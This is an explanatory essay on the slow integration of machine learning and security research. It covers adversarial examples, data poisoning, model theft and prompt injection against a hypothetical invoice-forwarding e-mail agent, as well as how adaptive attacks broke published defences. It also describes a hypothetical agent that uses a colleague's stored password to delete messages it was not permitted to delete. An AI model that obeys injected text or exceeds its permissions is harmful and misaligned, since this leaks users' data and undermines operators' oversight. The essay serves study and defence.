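# Machine learning and information security: why the two fields have been slow to integrate, and what a joint security roadmap for AI would need

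## What do machine learning and information security each study, and where do they overlap?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which engineers get a program to do something by fitting it to data. Information security, or cybersecurity, is the protection of computer systems and the information in them against deliberate attack. The two fields overlap wherever someone has a reason to attack a learning system. A spammer wants to get past a filter trained on old mail, for example, and a thief may want the patient records on which a hospital trained a diagnostic model. AI security is the work of protecting AI systems, their data and their surroundings against such attacks, and it needs knowledge from both fields. That knowledge is mostly split between the machine-learning community, which designs, trains and evaluates learning systems, and the security community.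 For about two decades, the two communities have studied attacks on AI largely separately.

### How engineers train and test a model

Programmers write plenty of code for a machine learning system, but they do not write the rules by which it decides. NCCoE, a cybersecurity centre within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), once described machine learning a bit loosely as the ability of computers "to learn on their own without being programmed".

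Take a spam filter. The older way to build one is for an expert to write rules: block any message from an unknown sender that contains such-and-such a phrase. NIST (2019) contrasted knowledge-based systems of this sort with the data-driven approach of machine learning, which adds security problems of its own in training and in use. For a learned filter, engineers collect a large number of messages, and people label each one as spam or not. The engineers then choose a model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers in it (the parameters, or weights), and run a procedure that adjusts those numbers until the function's answers match the labels as well as possible:

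$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is one message, $y_i$ is its label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's answer when its weights are $\theta$, and $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the answer gets further from the label. Training searches for the weights with the lowest average penalty. Engineers then test the model on labelled messages that they kept out of training, and if it scores well enough, they use it on new mail. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use the same kind of loop at a much larger scale. They first train the model to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of writing, then train it further on sample answers and human ratings so that it becomes helpful and declines harmful requests.

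The finished filter has no line of code that an engineer could read to find out why it blocked a message. Its behaviour and its flaws come from all the weights together, which is one reason the flaws are hard to patch. As Musser, Lohn and colleagues noted in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a report on a workshop of security and AI specialists, such flaws can depend on the particular training data in ways that are hard to predict before training is complete.

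The test score rests on an assumption too. In *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot (2018) pointed out that the designers of almost all learning algorithms assumed a model would meet the same kind of data in use as in training. He gives the example of a medical insurer's model that classifies applicants as at high risk of cancer, at high risk of diabetes, or at low risk. Given the records of someone who is merely short-sighted, the model will still assign one of these three classes, because it has no other possible output and nothing checks the input first. The assumption does little harm in translation or Go, but an attacker looks for the inputs on which it fails. An engineer can therefore learn rather little from a score of 99% on held-out mail about how the filter will do against someone trying to beat it.

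### What security work consists of

Security specialists begin with the attacker. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, break a security problem down into a valuable asset, an adversary who intends to steal, spoil or misuse it, and a vulnerability that the adversary can exploit. Musser and colleagues define a vulnerability as any set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a system's security policy. This includes programming errors, but also bad configuration, design decisions, and systems that interact unexpectedly.

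Lin and colleagues use an example from communications engineering to show how much difference an adversary makes. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and adds a checksum, a short number computed from the text. If noise garbles the text, Bob's own calculation won't match and he knows something went wrong. The checksum is useless against an eavesdropper who rewrites the message, even if she makes the same change that noise might have made, because she can compute a new checksum to match. Alice then needs a code that depends on a secret key. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that an attacker may be able to trigger a fault every time, even if it would occur by chance only once in a million uses.

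Calling a system secure is useful only if you say against whom. A threat model is a statement of who the attacker is, what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and what is to be protected. Suppose a firm gives its staff an assistant built on a language model, which reads and summarises incoming e-mail, looks things up in company files and sends replies. Because it takes actions as well as producing text, it is an AI agent. One threat model for it might describe a fraudster who wants unpaid invoices, can e-mail the staff but has no password, and knows roughly which product the firm uses. Another might describe a disgruntled administrator, against whom the firm would need different defences.

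*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classifies attacks partly by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the model, while in a black-box attack they can do little more than send it inputs and see its outputs. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it to learn how a system holds up in the worst case.

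Information security traditionally protects three properties. Confidentiality means that only people with a right to the information can read it. Integrity means that data and behaviour stay as the owner intended. Availability means that the system works when its users need it.

### Attacks on learning systems

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject posted to a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

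The best-known attack uses an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers have altered stop signs so that an image classifier classifies them as speed-limit signs, though a human driver would still see stop signs. In the notation above, training holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights $\theta$, whereas the attacker leaves the weights alone and looks for a small change $\delta$ to the input $x$ such that $f_\theta(x+\delta)$ is wrong.

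Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. A spammer who slips wrongly labelled messages into the mail from which a filter learns can teach it to let spam through, or to block so much legitimate mail that the firm switches it off. Spam filters were among the earliest targets. Vassilev and colleagues record that researchers demonstrated poisoning of two security products, a computer-worm detector in 2006 and a spam filter in 2008.

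An attacker may also want to steal the model or the data it was trained on. A rival with only a customer's access can ask a commercial model many questions and train an imitation on the answers. The copy saves the rival money, and Papernot adds that an attacker can also use it to find inputs that will fool the original, because different models tend to share many of their mistakes. In a membership-inference attack, the attacker learns only whether a given person's record was in the training set, but that reveals a diagnosis if a hospital trained its model solely on cancer patients.

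The attack that matters most for the firm's assistant is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material that a language model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. The fraudster sends what looks like an ordinary supplier's e-mail, but it includes a sentence telling the assistant to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. The assistant cannot reliably distinguish its user's requests from the contents of the mail it is processing, so it forwards the invoices. This attack breaches confidentiality, but the same method can also corrupt the assistant's work or stop it working, so Vassilev and colleagues list prompt injection under all the traditional headings. Prompt injection is more dangerous with agents, because an instruction that would have led a chatbot to print a silly sentence can lead an agent to send a file. The draft of the catalogue's next edition,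 which NIST (2026) released for comment in November, concentrates on attacks on agents.

### AI for security, AI security and AI safety

People use "AI" and "security" together to describe several different activities. In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, a guide for organisations that covers three overlapping areas: securing AI systems, using AI in cyber defence, and thwarting attackers who use AI. Only the first is AI security. In the other two, attackers or defenders use AI as a tool, and a natural name for the defenders' side is AI for security. AI safety is a separate subject, concerned with preventing serious harm by AI systems, including harm that no attacker intended.

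Suppose a firm uses a machine learning filter to screen messages for fraud before they reach anyone. If a crude phishing message gets through because the filter is mediocre, AI for security has failed. But the filter is itself an AI system, so if the sender had carefully shaped the message to exploit a blind spot in the model, the firm would also have an AI security problem.

The incident in which invoices went to the fraudster is clearly a case of AI security, because it has an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability. A break-in by someone who steals an administrator's password and copies the assistant's stored mail is also a case, though less obviously. A security team could deal with the break-in without knowing any machine learning, and Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks to conventional catalogues. But Papernot remarks that a model can only be as secure as the system that hosts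 it, which seems right, and a definition of AI security limited to the model would miss the way many thieves get in.

Suppose instead that the assistant confuses two clients with similar names and sends one of them the other's draft contract. This breaches confidentiality, as it did with the invoices, but nobody attacked the system, so better defenses against attackers would not have helped. If the harm is serious, this is a failure of AI safety.

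There is a stranger case, in which the assistant, told to clear a backlog, finds that it lacks permission to delete messages and uses a colleague's stored password to do it anyway. NIST and two other US agencies, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave this kind of event a name in October 2026. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the definition: in a "control incident" an agent takes significant actions without instruction that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. In a cybersecurity incident the computer system is the target, whereas here the AI system is the source. The agencies count an action that results from prompt injection as instructed, so the forwarded invoices fall outside the definition. (Their term in full is "SI control incident". As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI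 agent identity and authorization* explains, a September 2026 executive order has US agencies write "super intelligence" where everyone else writes AI, and the phrase implies nothing about how capable the system is.)

The definitions clearly differ on misuse. Suppose an employee coaxes the assistant into drafting fraudulent letters that its developers trained it to refuse. Lin and colleagues sort failures by intent, so they would class this deliberate bypass as a security failure, though they note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 treats malicious use as a safety risk. Qi and colleagues offer a division that seems more workable: security protects the system from attackers, and safety protects the outside world from the system. Under this division, the employee broke a safeguard, which is a security failure even if the letters are too clumsy to deceive anyone, and any harm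 to the letters' victims is a safety matter. The firm can therefore classify the same event as both.

Qi and colleagues worry that researchers will ask for "AI safety" rules and intend them to cover attackers without saying so, while legislators who learned the older distinction between safety and security from aviation or nuclear power will write rules that cover only accidents. The US National Science Foundation has already made a similar distinction in its funding. Its programme on safe learning systems expressly excluded research on securing them against adversaries.

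### What integration would look like

The easiest way for an outsider to check whether the two communities have grown together is to look at who publishes with whom, and where. In 2021, Chen, Xie and colleagues invited specialists in machine learning, computer security and AI safety to *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems*, a one-day workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. They described the workshop as among the first attempts to bridge the gap between security and safety research. A workshop takes little commitment, however, and it would be stronger evidence if the same researchers regularly published at the main conferences of both fields, or if papers in one field routinely built on results from the other. Joint authorship of working documents is also a fair sign. The 2025 NIST catalogue had authors from a government computer-security division, a university, the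 network company Cisco, and the American and British government institutes for AI testing.

It is harder to judge whether the two fields share a vocabulary. Vassilev and colleagues report notable differences between the communities. For example, what security specialists call "confidentiality", researchers in adversarial machine learning tend to call "privacy", whether the problem is the theft of a company's model or the exposure of a person's data. The meaning of "vulnerability" is also unsettled. Musser and colleagues ask whether wearing sunglasses to defeat face recognition counts as an attack on the system. NIST has been drafting a common terminology since 2019 and is still revising it. The attacks have changed so much in that time that any glossary would have needed rewriting, so the continued revision doesn't necessarily mean that the effort has failed to take hold. A better test is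 whether engineers from both fields would describe the same flaw in the same words.

Most participants at the July 2022 workshop behind Musser and colleagues' report wanted security built into every stage of AI development, and wanted adversarial machine learning researchers and security practitioners to work together more closely. For the e-mail assistant, integration would mean that a security engineer helps decide whether it may send mail at all, before anyone builds the feature, and has the authority to delay its release. Hiring a team of testers a week before launch would be a much weaker sign of integration.

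The last sign is common procedures for handling flaws. In ordinary software, coordinated disclosure lets someone who finds a vulnerability report it privately to those able to fix it before it becomes public. Similarly, a researcher who discovers that the assistant forwards invoices on request should know where to send the report, and the recipient should know what to do with it. Common procedures are also needed once an attack is under way. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a May 2026 NIST workshop with more than 400 participants. The workshop found limits in the usual incident procedures, since disconnecting one infected computer from the network may not stop an agent that has access to many connected services. NIST now plans to revise its standard incident guidance. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the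 agency is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. If NIST writes both parts, the same guidance would cover the stolen invoices and the misdirected contract.

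## How did the two research communities develop apart, and how separate are they now?

Guidance that covers both fields is arriving more than twenty years after researchers first worked out how to attack a learned spam filter. Biggio and Roli published a history of this research, *Wild Patterns*, in 2018, partly because they thought newer researchers had its starting date wrong. They had taken part in much of the work they describe, as members of an engineering department at the University of Cagliari, so their history is a participants' account that argues a position.

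### Attacks on filters, 2004 to 2012

The filters that researchers attacked first were linear classifiers, about the simplest kind of model there is. Training gives each word a weight, and the filter adds up the weights of the words in a message:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is 1 if word $j$ occurs in the message and 0 otherwise, $w_j$ is that word's weight, and $b$ is a constant. The filter blocks any message with a score above zero. For example, if $b$ is zero and the weights are 2 for "prize", 1 for "free" and −2 for "meeting", a message containing "free" and "prize" scores 3, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer misspells "prize", the score falls to 1. Adding "meeting" as well lowers it to −1, and the message gets through, though someone reading it would hardly notice the changes.

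Dalvi and colleagues studied this kind of evasion systematically in *Adversarial Classification* (2004), and Lowd and Meek did so soon afterwards. According to Biggio and Roli, this work showed that a few well-chosen changes could fool a linear filter and leave the message readable. A spammer gains most by first changing the words with the largest weights, whether positive or negative. Researchers had a rough defence before 2010, training filters with more even weights so that a spammer would have to change more words.

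Spammers were meanwhile doing much the same by trial and error. In 2005 they began putting the text of a message into an attached picture, where word-based filters would miss it. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam pictures and with software that extracts text from images. The spammers then added random noise to the pictures, which made them resemble the distorted-letter puzzles that websites use to block spam bots. Biggio and Roli conclude that designers should simulate attacks before releasing a system, because a defender who only reacts has no protection against a new trick.

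Barreno and colleagues' *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), presented at a security conference, extended the question from spam to learning systems in general. It distinguished attacks on the training data from attacks on a finished model, which researchers now call poisoning and evasion. In 2007, NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, hosted a workshop on adversarial environments, and the journal *Machine Learning* followed with a special issue. A longer-lived series, the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec), became established in the security community. It held its tenth edition in 2017 and, according to rankdblp's listing, its eighteenth in 2025 at CCS, one of the four main academic security conferences.

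By 2011 the two sides were irritated with each other. Rieck (2011), in *Computer Security and Machine Learning*, complained that many researchers had used security merely as "a playground for benchmarking learning methods". Little of their work had proved practical, and security researchers had grown sceptical of the approach. Rieck's slides for the same talk contrasted two stock reactions, "This doesn't work!" and "That's already solved!", presumably from the security side and the learning side respectively.

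Rieck thought that most research had dealt with only two of a security team's needs, accuracy and speed. The team also has to understand why the system raised an alarm and be able to correct it on the spot. The system also has to survive attack, since anything added to a security system becomes a target. Sommer and Paxson, who studied network intrusion detection, were more pessimistic and had suggested in 2010 that machine learning should only prepare data for other tools. Rieck disagreed, arguing that it belonged in the front line.

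This was mostly an argument about using AI for security. Rieck listed the security of the learning system itself last, and it came up only because people wanted to use learned detectors where attackers would encounter them. That may help explain why machine-learning researchers with other interests paid so little attention.

The most deliberate attempt to bring the fields together in these years was a week-long workshop in September 2012 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science seminars. (Biggio and Roli date it to 2013, the year its proceedings came out.) Dagstuhl's *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (2012) lists 29 participants. Most came from universities, with one each from Google, Microsoft, SoundCloud and Germany's federal office for information security. Throughout the week they discussed an "uneasiness with machine learning" among people who might use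 it for security. They also wanted a proper definition of security for learning algorithms, and benchmarks to test it.

The organisers turned the results into a manifesto. In it, Joseph, Laskov and colleagues (2013) noted how little work there was on learning methods with provable guarantees against attack, and made such guarantees a priority. They also named possible applications outside the usual scope of computer security, including plagiarism detection and computer vision, "particularly in the context of biometrics". Within about two years computer vision had become the field's main focus, and most of the researchers responsible had come from outside this group.

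### Two routes to the same discovery

In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov, who had both been at Dagstuhl, built a detector for malicious PDF files and tried to evade it. One version used a nonlinear model, in which the effect of one feature depends on the others, so an attacker has no fixed list of weights to work from. Their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files they tested. They had no rigorous explanation, but guessed that the model's transformation of the data was too hard for an attacker to invert.

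Biggio and several colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov themselves, suspected that the attack had simply been too weak. An attacker does not have to invert the model. It is enough to know which small change to the file would lower its score fastest, and the gradient of $f$ gives exactly that. So they wrote the attack as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{x'} f(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x') \le d_{\max}$$

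The attacker starts from a malicious file $x$ and looks for an altered version $x'$ that the model scores as innocent with as much confidence as possible. The altered file must stay within a distance $d_{\max}$ of the original, and its malicious code must still work. The attacker computes the gradient, takes a small step that lowers the score, checks both constraints and repeats. With a linear filter, the gradient is the list of word weights, so this method generalises the old spam attack. The method worked against neural networks and other nonlinear models, and produced adversarial examples from images of handwritten digits. An attacker with no access to the model could train a substitute on similar data, attack that, and expect the result to fool the original too. Šrndić and Laskov later used the method to defeat the kind of detector they had thought robust.

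A few months after that paper came out, at the end of 2013, Szegedy and colleagues posted theirs. They worked on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, and security was not their starting point. They wanted to find out what a network trained to recognise objects had actually learned, so they searched for the smallest alteration to a picture that would change the network's answer:

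$$\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{y}(x') \ne \hat{y}(x)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the class that the network picks. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected the search to alter the background or the shape of the object in some way that a person would see. The changes turned out to be almost imperceptible. Biggio and Roli describe this as a parallel discovery from different premises, and point to a talk in which Ian Goodfellow, a prominent deep-learning researcher, explains it in the same way.

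The two formulas are similar but suit different purposes. Someone studying how unstable a network is will want the smallest change that alters its answer, while a spammer will alter a message as heavily as he can while it still sells something. Biggio and Roli say the main misconception in the later literature is that adversarial examples have to be minimal changes. They recommend plotting a model's accuracy against attacks of increasing strength, because the model that scores best on clean data may do worse than another when attacked.

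### What the late meeting cost

Biggio and Roli argue that adversarial machine learning began no later than 2004, and that a large literature after 2014 rediscovered much of it. Researchers reinvented attacks that follow the gradient in repeated steps. They also reinvented the use of a substitute model, which had been in print since 2013, and used it to break a well-known defence for deep networks. In 2017, others gave the name "backdoor" to attacks in which tampered training data cause a model to misread, for example, a stop sign with a particular mark, but the older taxonomy already covered this kind of poisoning. Older papers used "targeted" for attacks on particular users or samples, while some newer ones use it for attacks that aim at a particular wrong answer.

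A small community at the border between the two fields seems to have done the early work, which newcomers from both sides overlooked when deep learning made the subject fashionable. Separate publication venues don't fully explain the oversight, because some of the early work appeared at machine-learning conferences. The 2007 workshop was held at a leading one, and another, ICML, published an attack by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov on the training of a standard classifier in 2012. Their 2013 evasion paper also appeared at a machine-learning conference. Machine-learning researchers were not the only ones to forget this work, since Biggio and Roli find the wrong starting date in papers on both computer security and computer vision.

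Biggio and Roli give good examples of duplicated work, but they do not estimate how much the delay mattered, and they have an interest in showing that their own work came first. The newcomers also deserve some credit, because their near-invisible changes to photographs surprised people, as Biggio and Roli acknowledge, and attracted far more researchers than a decade of workshops had. In 2018, Biggio and Roli reported more than 150 preprints from the previous two years on countermeasures to adversarial examples. A list of adversarial-example papers kept by the researcher Nicholas Carlini had grown to 13,697 entries by September 2025, and a continuation on a Waseda University page adds 2,806 from the following year. These counts are approximate because an automatic classifier picks the new entries, and the lists cover a broader range of papers than the 2018 figure. The newcomers seem to have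 missed the older habit of asking who the attacker is and what he can do.

### Measuring the separation in 2026

There appears to be no published study of how often machine learning and security researchers write papers together, so nobody can say precisely how separate the two communities are or whether they have grown closer. Such a study does exist for AI safety and AI ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics.

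Such a study would have to account for the fields' unequal sizes. If there were ten machine-learning researchers for every security researcher and they paired off at random, about 83% of the pairs would still fall within a single field (by coincidence, nearly the figure for safety and ethics). A high percentage alone would therefore be weak evidence that the two fields are separate.

Paper counts give some indirect evidence of how separate the two communities are. *Landseer* (2026), a study of defences for machine-learning systems, collects 54 works and breaks them down by venue. Of these, 28 come from the three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and only 7 from the four main security conferences.

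For their size, the security conferences may well be doing more of this work than the machine-learning conferences, which supplied four times as many of the defences but seem to be something like ten times as large. According to figures in *Unveiling the Sentinels* (2023), the four security conferences published 647 papers in 2021. The three machine-learning conferences accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026, which is about 2,400 per meeting, or more than 7,000 in a year when all three meet. The comparison is crude because the years do not match and both fields have grown. It also relies on 54 papers that one team selected for its own purposes, so it can't settle the matter.

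The machine-learning total comes from a forum post, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which used a language model to sort every accepted paper by title and abstract. It put 298 papers under adversarial robustness and 286 under red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its failures. Together they make up about 1% of everything the three conferences accepted. The real share of security work must be higher, because the categories were designed for AI safety and didn't include data poisoning or model theft, and the language model may have filed some papers on fooling image classifiers under general reliability. Even so, security is probably a small part of machine learning. The count also doesn't distinguish security specialists who publish at ICML from other authors.

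Machine learning takes up a much larger part of the security field's attention. *NDSS'25 Statistics* (Okhravi and Pöpper, 2025) ranks "ML/AI/LLM Security" as the most common topic among both accepted and rejected papers at NDSS, another of the four security conferences, but gives no numbers for each topic. Total submissions nearly doubled in a year, from 694 to 1,311, though Pöpper, who co-chaired the programme, thinks this was largely because NDSS had moved up in Chinese conference rankings. Writing for NDSS (2025), Pöpper adds that AI security did not have the highest acceptance rate of any topic and was perhaps a "noisy area" of mixed quality. The programme published by ACM CCS that year also gave the subject its own heading, "Machine Learning and Security".

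These figures show what security researchers write about, but not whether they work with machine-learning researchers or whether the two groups would accept each other's papers. The guidance for the 2027 edition of USENIX Security, the largest of the four conferences in the 2021 figures, suggests that they sometimes would not. USENIX reminds authors that the conference "remains a systems security venue" and will reject papers outside its scope without review. Every paper on machine learning must describe the attacker, the parts of the system open to attack, and how general and practical the attack is. A paper on making a model more robust to random noise is out of scope, although it would be ordinary at a machine-learning conference.

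### Conferences that belong to both fields

Machine-learning conferences continued to host workshops on the subject. The organisers of *Towards Trustworthy ML*, a workshop at ICLR in 2020, wanted to bring together people from machine learning, computer security, data privacy and fairness. They observed that much of the existing work dealt with neat mathematical problems that were "hard to translate to the threats that target real-world systems". Rieck had said something similar about a different kind of research nine years earlier.

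In May 2022 Papernot circulated the first call for papers for a permanent conference, the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), which he chaired with Patrick McDaniel. Its stated aim was to help develop "a unified, coherent scientific community", which implies that one did not yet exist. The conference first met in February 2023. The following year Papernot told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that a community which had begun in workshops at machine-learning and security conferences now had "its own home". The fourth conference took place in Munich in March 2026, and IEEE describes its scope as the security, privacy and fairness of learning systems. According to BIFOLD, one of its two programme chairs was Konrad Rieck, who had made the complaint about the playground fifteen years earlier.

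In June 2026 a second conference, with a more practical emphasis, started at Stanford. Stanford Security Lab's *The Real World AI Security conference 2026* (2026) describes it as a new annual meeting of academic researchers and industry practitioners. Its speakers came from a wider range of backgrounds than Dagstuhl's. OpenAI staff spoke about real-world attacks on agents, Google Workspace engineers described their defences against prompt injection, and security firms such as Palo Alto Networks and Trail of Bits were also on the programme. In two sessions on safety, researchers from that field presented work on language models that recognise when they are being tested and on models that pick up harmful behaviour in unexpected ways. The conference is still too new to have produced much joint research.

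Researchers from the two fields also present work at each other's established conferences. CISPA, a German research centre for information security, had 16 papers at ICML in 2026 (CISPA, 2026). In October 2025 Biggio gave the keynote "Wild Patterns: Twenty Years of Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning Security" at RAID, a security conference. The title places the start of the field around 2005, rather than 2014.

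The two fields were slow to integrate, with nineteen years between *Adversarial Classification* and the first SaTML. That description no longer fits specialists in attacks on AI, who now have shared conferences and whose subject is a central one at security conferences. It probably still fits the much larger number of people who build models without specialising in attacks or defences, but the evidence is thin and consists mainly of that rough 1% figure. Dedicated conferences help specialists from both fields find each other but do less to reach everyone else. AISec had been running for years by 2013, yet deep-learning researchers still discovered adversarial examples independently, and people who train language models can skip SaTML just as easily.

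## Why do the two fields disagree about what counts as evidence?

A machine-learning researcher judges a spam filter by its score on held-out mail, while a security researcher wants to know how well the filter will work against someone who has studied it. The same filter could easily draw both of the stock reactions on Rieck's slides, "This doesn't work!" and "That's already solved!" Both standards make sense for the questions they were meant to answer, but researchers in both fields have published a lot of weak evidence, often after borrowing a method from the other field without the precautions that go with it.

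### Averages and worst cases

Let the penalty $\ell$ be 1 if the model gets an input wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The usual measure in machine learning is then the average penalty, or error rate, on data that resemble the training data:

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),\, y)\big]$$

To measure the worst case, researchers let an attacker alter each input first:

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\Big]$$

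Here $\Delta$ is the set of changes open to the attacker, such as shifting each colour value in a photograph by up to 3%, and the attacker picks whichever change does the most damage. A model may have an error rate of 5% on ordinary photographs and 100% on altered ones. Random testing would not reveal the problem. The forum post *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* points out that the damaging changes can exist in enormous numbers and still be too rare for anyone to find one by chance.

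Even $R_{\text{adv}}$ is an average over inputs. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes that machine-learning papers usually call a network robust if it correctly classifies a certain percentage of altered test examples, and questions whether this convention fits deployed systems. A thief can look for the photograph that is easiest to alter instead of using one drawn at random.

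Security researchers judge a defence by its worst case rather than its average performance. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Attacker Moves Second* that in computer security and cryptography, a defence is robust if the strongest human attackers, with large amounts of computing power, cannot reliably get past it. Security researchers also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a principle they trace to Auguste Kerckhoffs's writing on ciphers in 1883.

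Much of the practical difference comes from repetition. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it stops 100 in a row is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

An attacker needs only 69 tries for a better than even chance of getting past a filter that stops 99% of attacks. If engineers improve the filter tenfold, so that it stops 99.9%, the attacker needs 693, which is not many for someone with a script. These figures are for independent attempts, but a filter that blocks a message once will normally block it again, so the attacker has to vary it. An attacker who learns something from each refusal should still do better than the 63% chance that 100 independent tries would give against the original filter. Once a message gets through, the attacker can send it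 to thousands of other people.

How much this matters depends on how much harm a single successful attack can do. With ordinary spam, the nuisance grows with the share of messages that get through, so an average is a sensible measure and 1% is a good result. With the e-mail assistant that can forward invoices, the fraudster may need to succeed only once. The same model could do both jobs, and its test score would be adequate evidence for using it to filter spam but poor evidence for using it in the assistant.

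### Rare attacks and false alarms

Averages mislead in a different way when attacks are rare. Suppose a firm's intrusion detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless events, and that one event in 10,000 is an attack. Among a million events there are 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 99. It also raises an alarm on 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless events. The probability that an alarm is genuine is therefore

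$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.0098$$

About 1% of the detector's alarms are correct, so an analyst has to investigate roughly a hundred false alarms for every real attack. Its overall accuracy is 99%, which is lower than the 99.99% a detector would score by never raising an alarm, because only one event in 10,000 is an attack.

Security specialists use the term "base-rate fallacy" for the mistake of judging a detector without considering how common attacks are. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with one attack for every hundred harmless events. A detector that catches nearly all attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events would then raise about as many false alarms as true ones. With one attack for every 10,000 harmless events, the false-alarm rate would have to fall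 from 1% to about 0.01% before half the alarms were genuine. A machine-learning paper that improves detection from 98% to 99% may therefore be a real advance and still make almost no difference to an analyst's daily work.

### Defences that failed under a harder test

When deep-learning researchers began studying adversarial examples, they also published defences. At first they tested these defences much as they would test any other model, by running standard attacks and reporting a score. An adaptive attack is a different test, because the attacker designs it with knowledge of the particular defence.

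In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defences from that year's ICLR that were supposed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven had looked strong largely because they made the standard attack software malfunction. The team got past six of these completely and the seventh partly, within the limits each defence's paper had set on the attacker. Accuracy under attack fell to zero for four of the defences.

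The better of the remaining two defences, which trains a model on adversarial examples, partly held up. The model still classified 47% of a standard collection of small photographs correctly under attack, compared with about 95% for an ordinary network that is not under attack.

Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to show that a defence fails, whereas its designer has to show that no attack can succeed. No number of failed attacks can establish that. Only a mathematical proof could, and only for the kinds of attack it covers (the team left out two papers that offered proofs). The realistic alternative is to have someone try seriously to break the defence, and to check that the attempt was competent. For example, an attacker who may alter a picture without limit should always be able to fool the model. If the test attack fails even then, the attack is faulty,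 and its other failures are not evidence of security.

Machine-learning researchers adopted the idea of adaptive attacks, but this did not settle what counts as evidence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS whose designers had attempted adaptive tests, and defeated all of them. They concluded that such tests cannot be automated, because each needs careful tuning to the defence, and that no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen.

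Benchmarks are a large part of how machine learning has made progress, because they let hundreds of teams compare their models on the same data with the same score. If each defence needs its own test, the results no longer rank defences fairly. They also depend on the skill of the tester, who is usually the designer and has spent months getting the defence to work, with little to gain from breaking it.

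Tramèr and colleagues picked their thirteen targets to illustrate a range of strategies, so the failure of all thirteen does not imply that every published defence is worthless. The ICLR figures are better evidence of how common the problem was, because Athalye and colleagues included every defence at the conference that met their criteria. Standards seem to have risen since. According to *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), the guidelines from Tramèr's group greatly reduced the number of poor defences that attract attention, though few defences of any kind have kept an advantage under them. But the problem persists in image research. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu attribute the good reputation of one widely used defence partly to improper evaluation.

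Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks against twelve recent defences for language models and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. Many designers had tested only against a fixed list of known attacks, so their results did not show whether the defences would withstand new ones. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, judged evaluation in this area to be worse than it had been for adversarial examples a decade earlier.

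### When security researchers test learned detectors

Rieck found security researchers sceptical of machine learning, and CPS-VO's *Panel*, an undated abstract for a discussion of machine learning and security, likewise describes "deep distrust" among researchers after more than twenty years of work. Its reasons include models that nobody can inspect, a lack of tests against adversaries who adapt, and no consistent way to benchmark defences. Yet many security researchers were publishing detectors based on machine learning, and they made testing errors that a careful statistician would have caught.

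Sommer and Paxson, whose pessimism Rieck disputed, warned in 2010 that machine learning is much better at finding examples similar to its training data than at detecting something new, which is what people wanted from an intrusion detector. Real network traffic also varies so much that a detector tuned in a laboratory may behave differently once installed.

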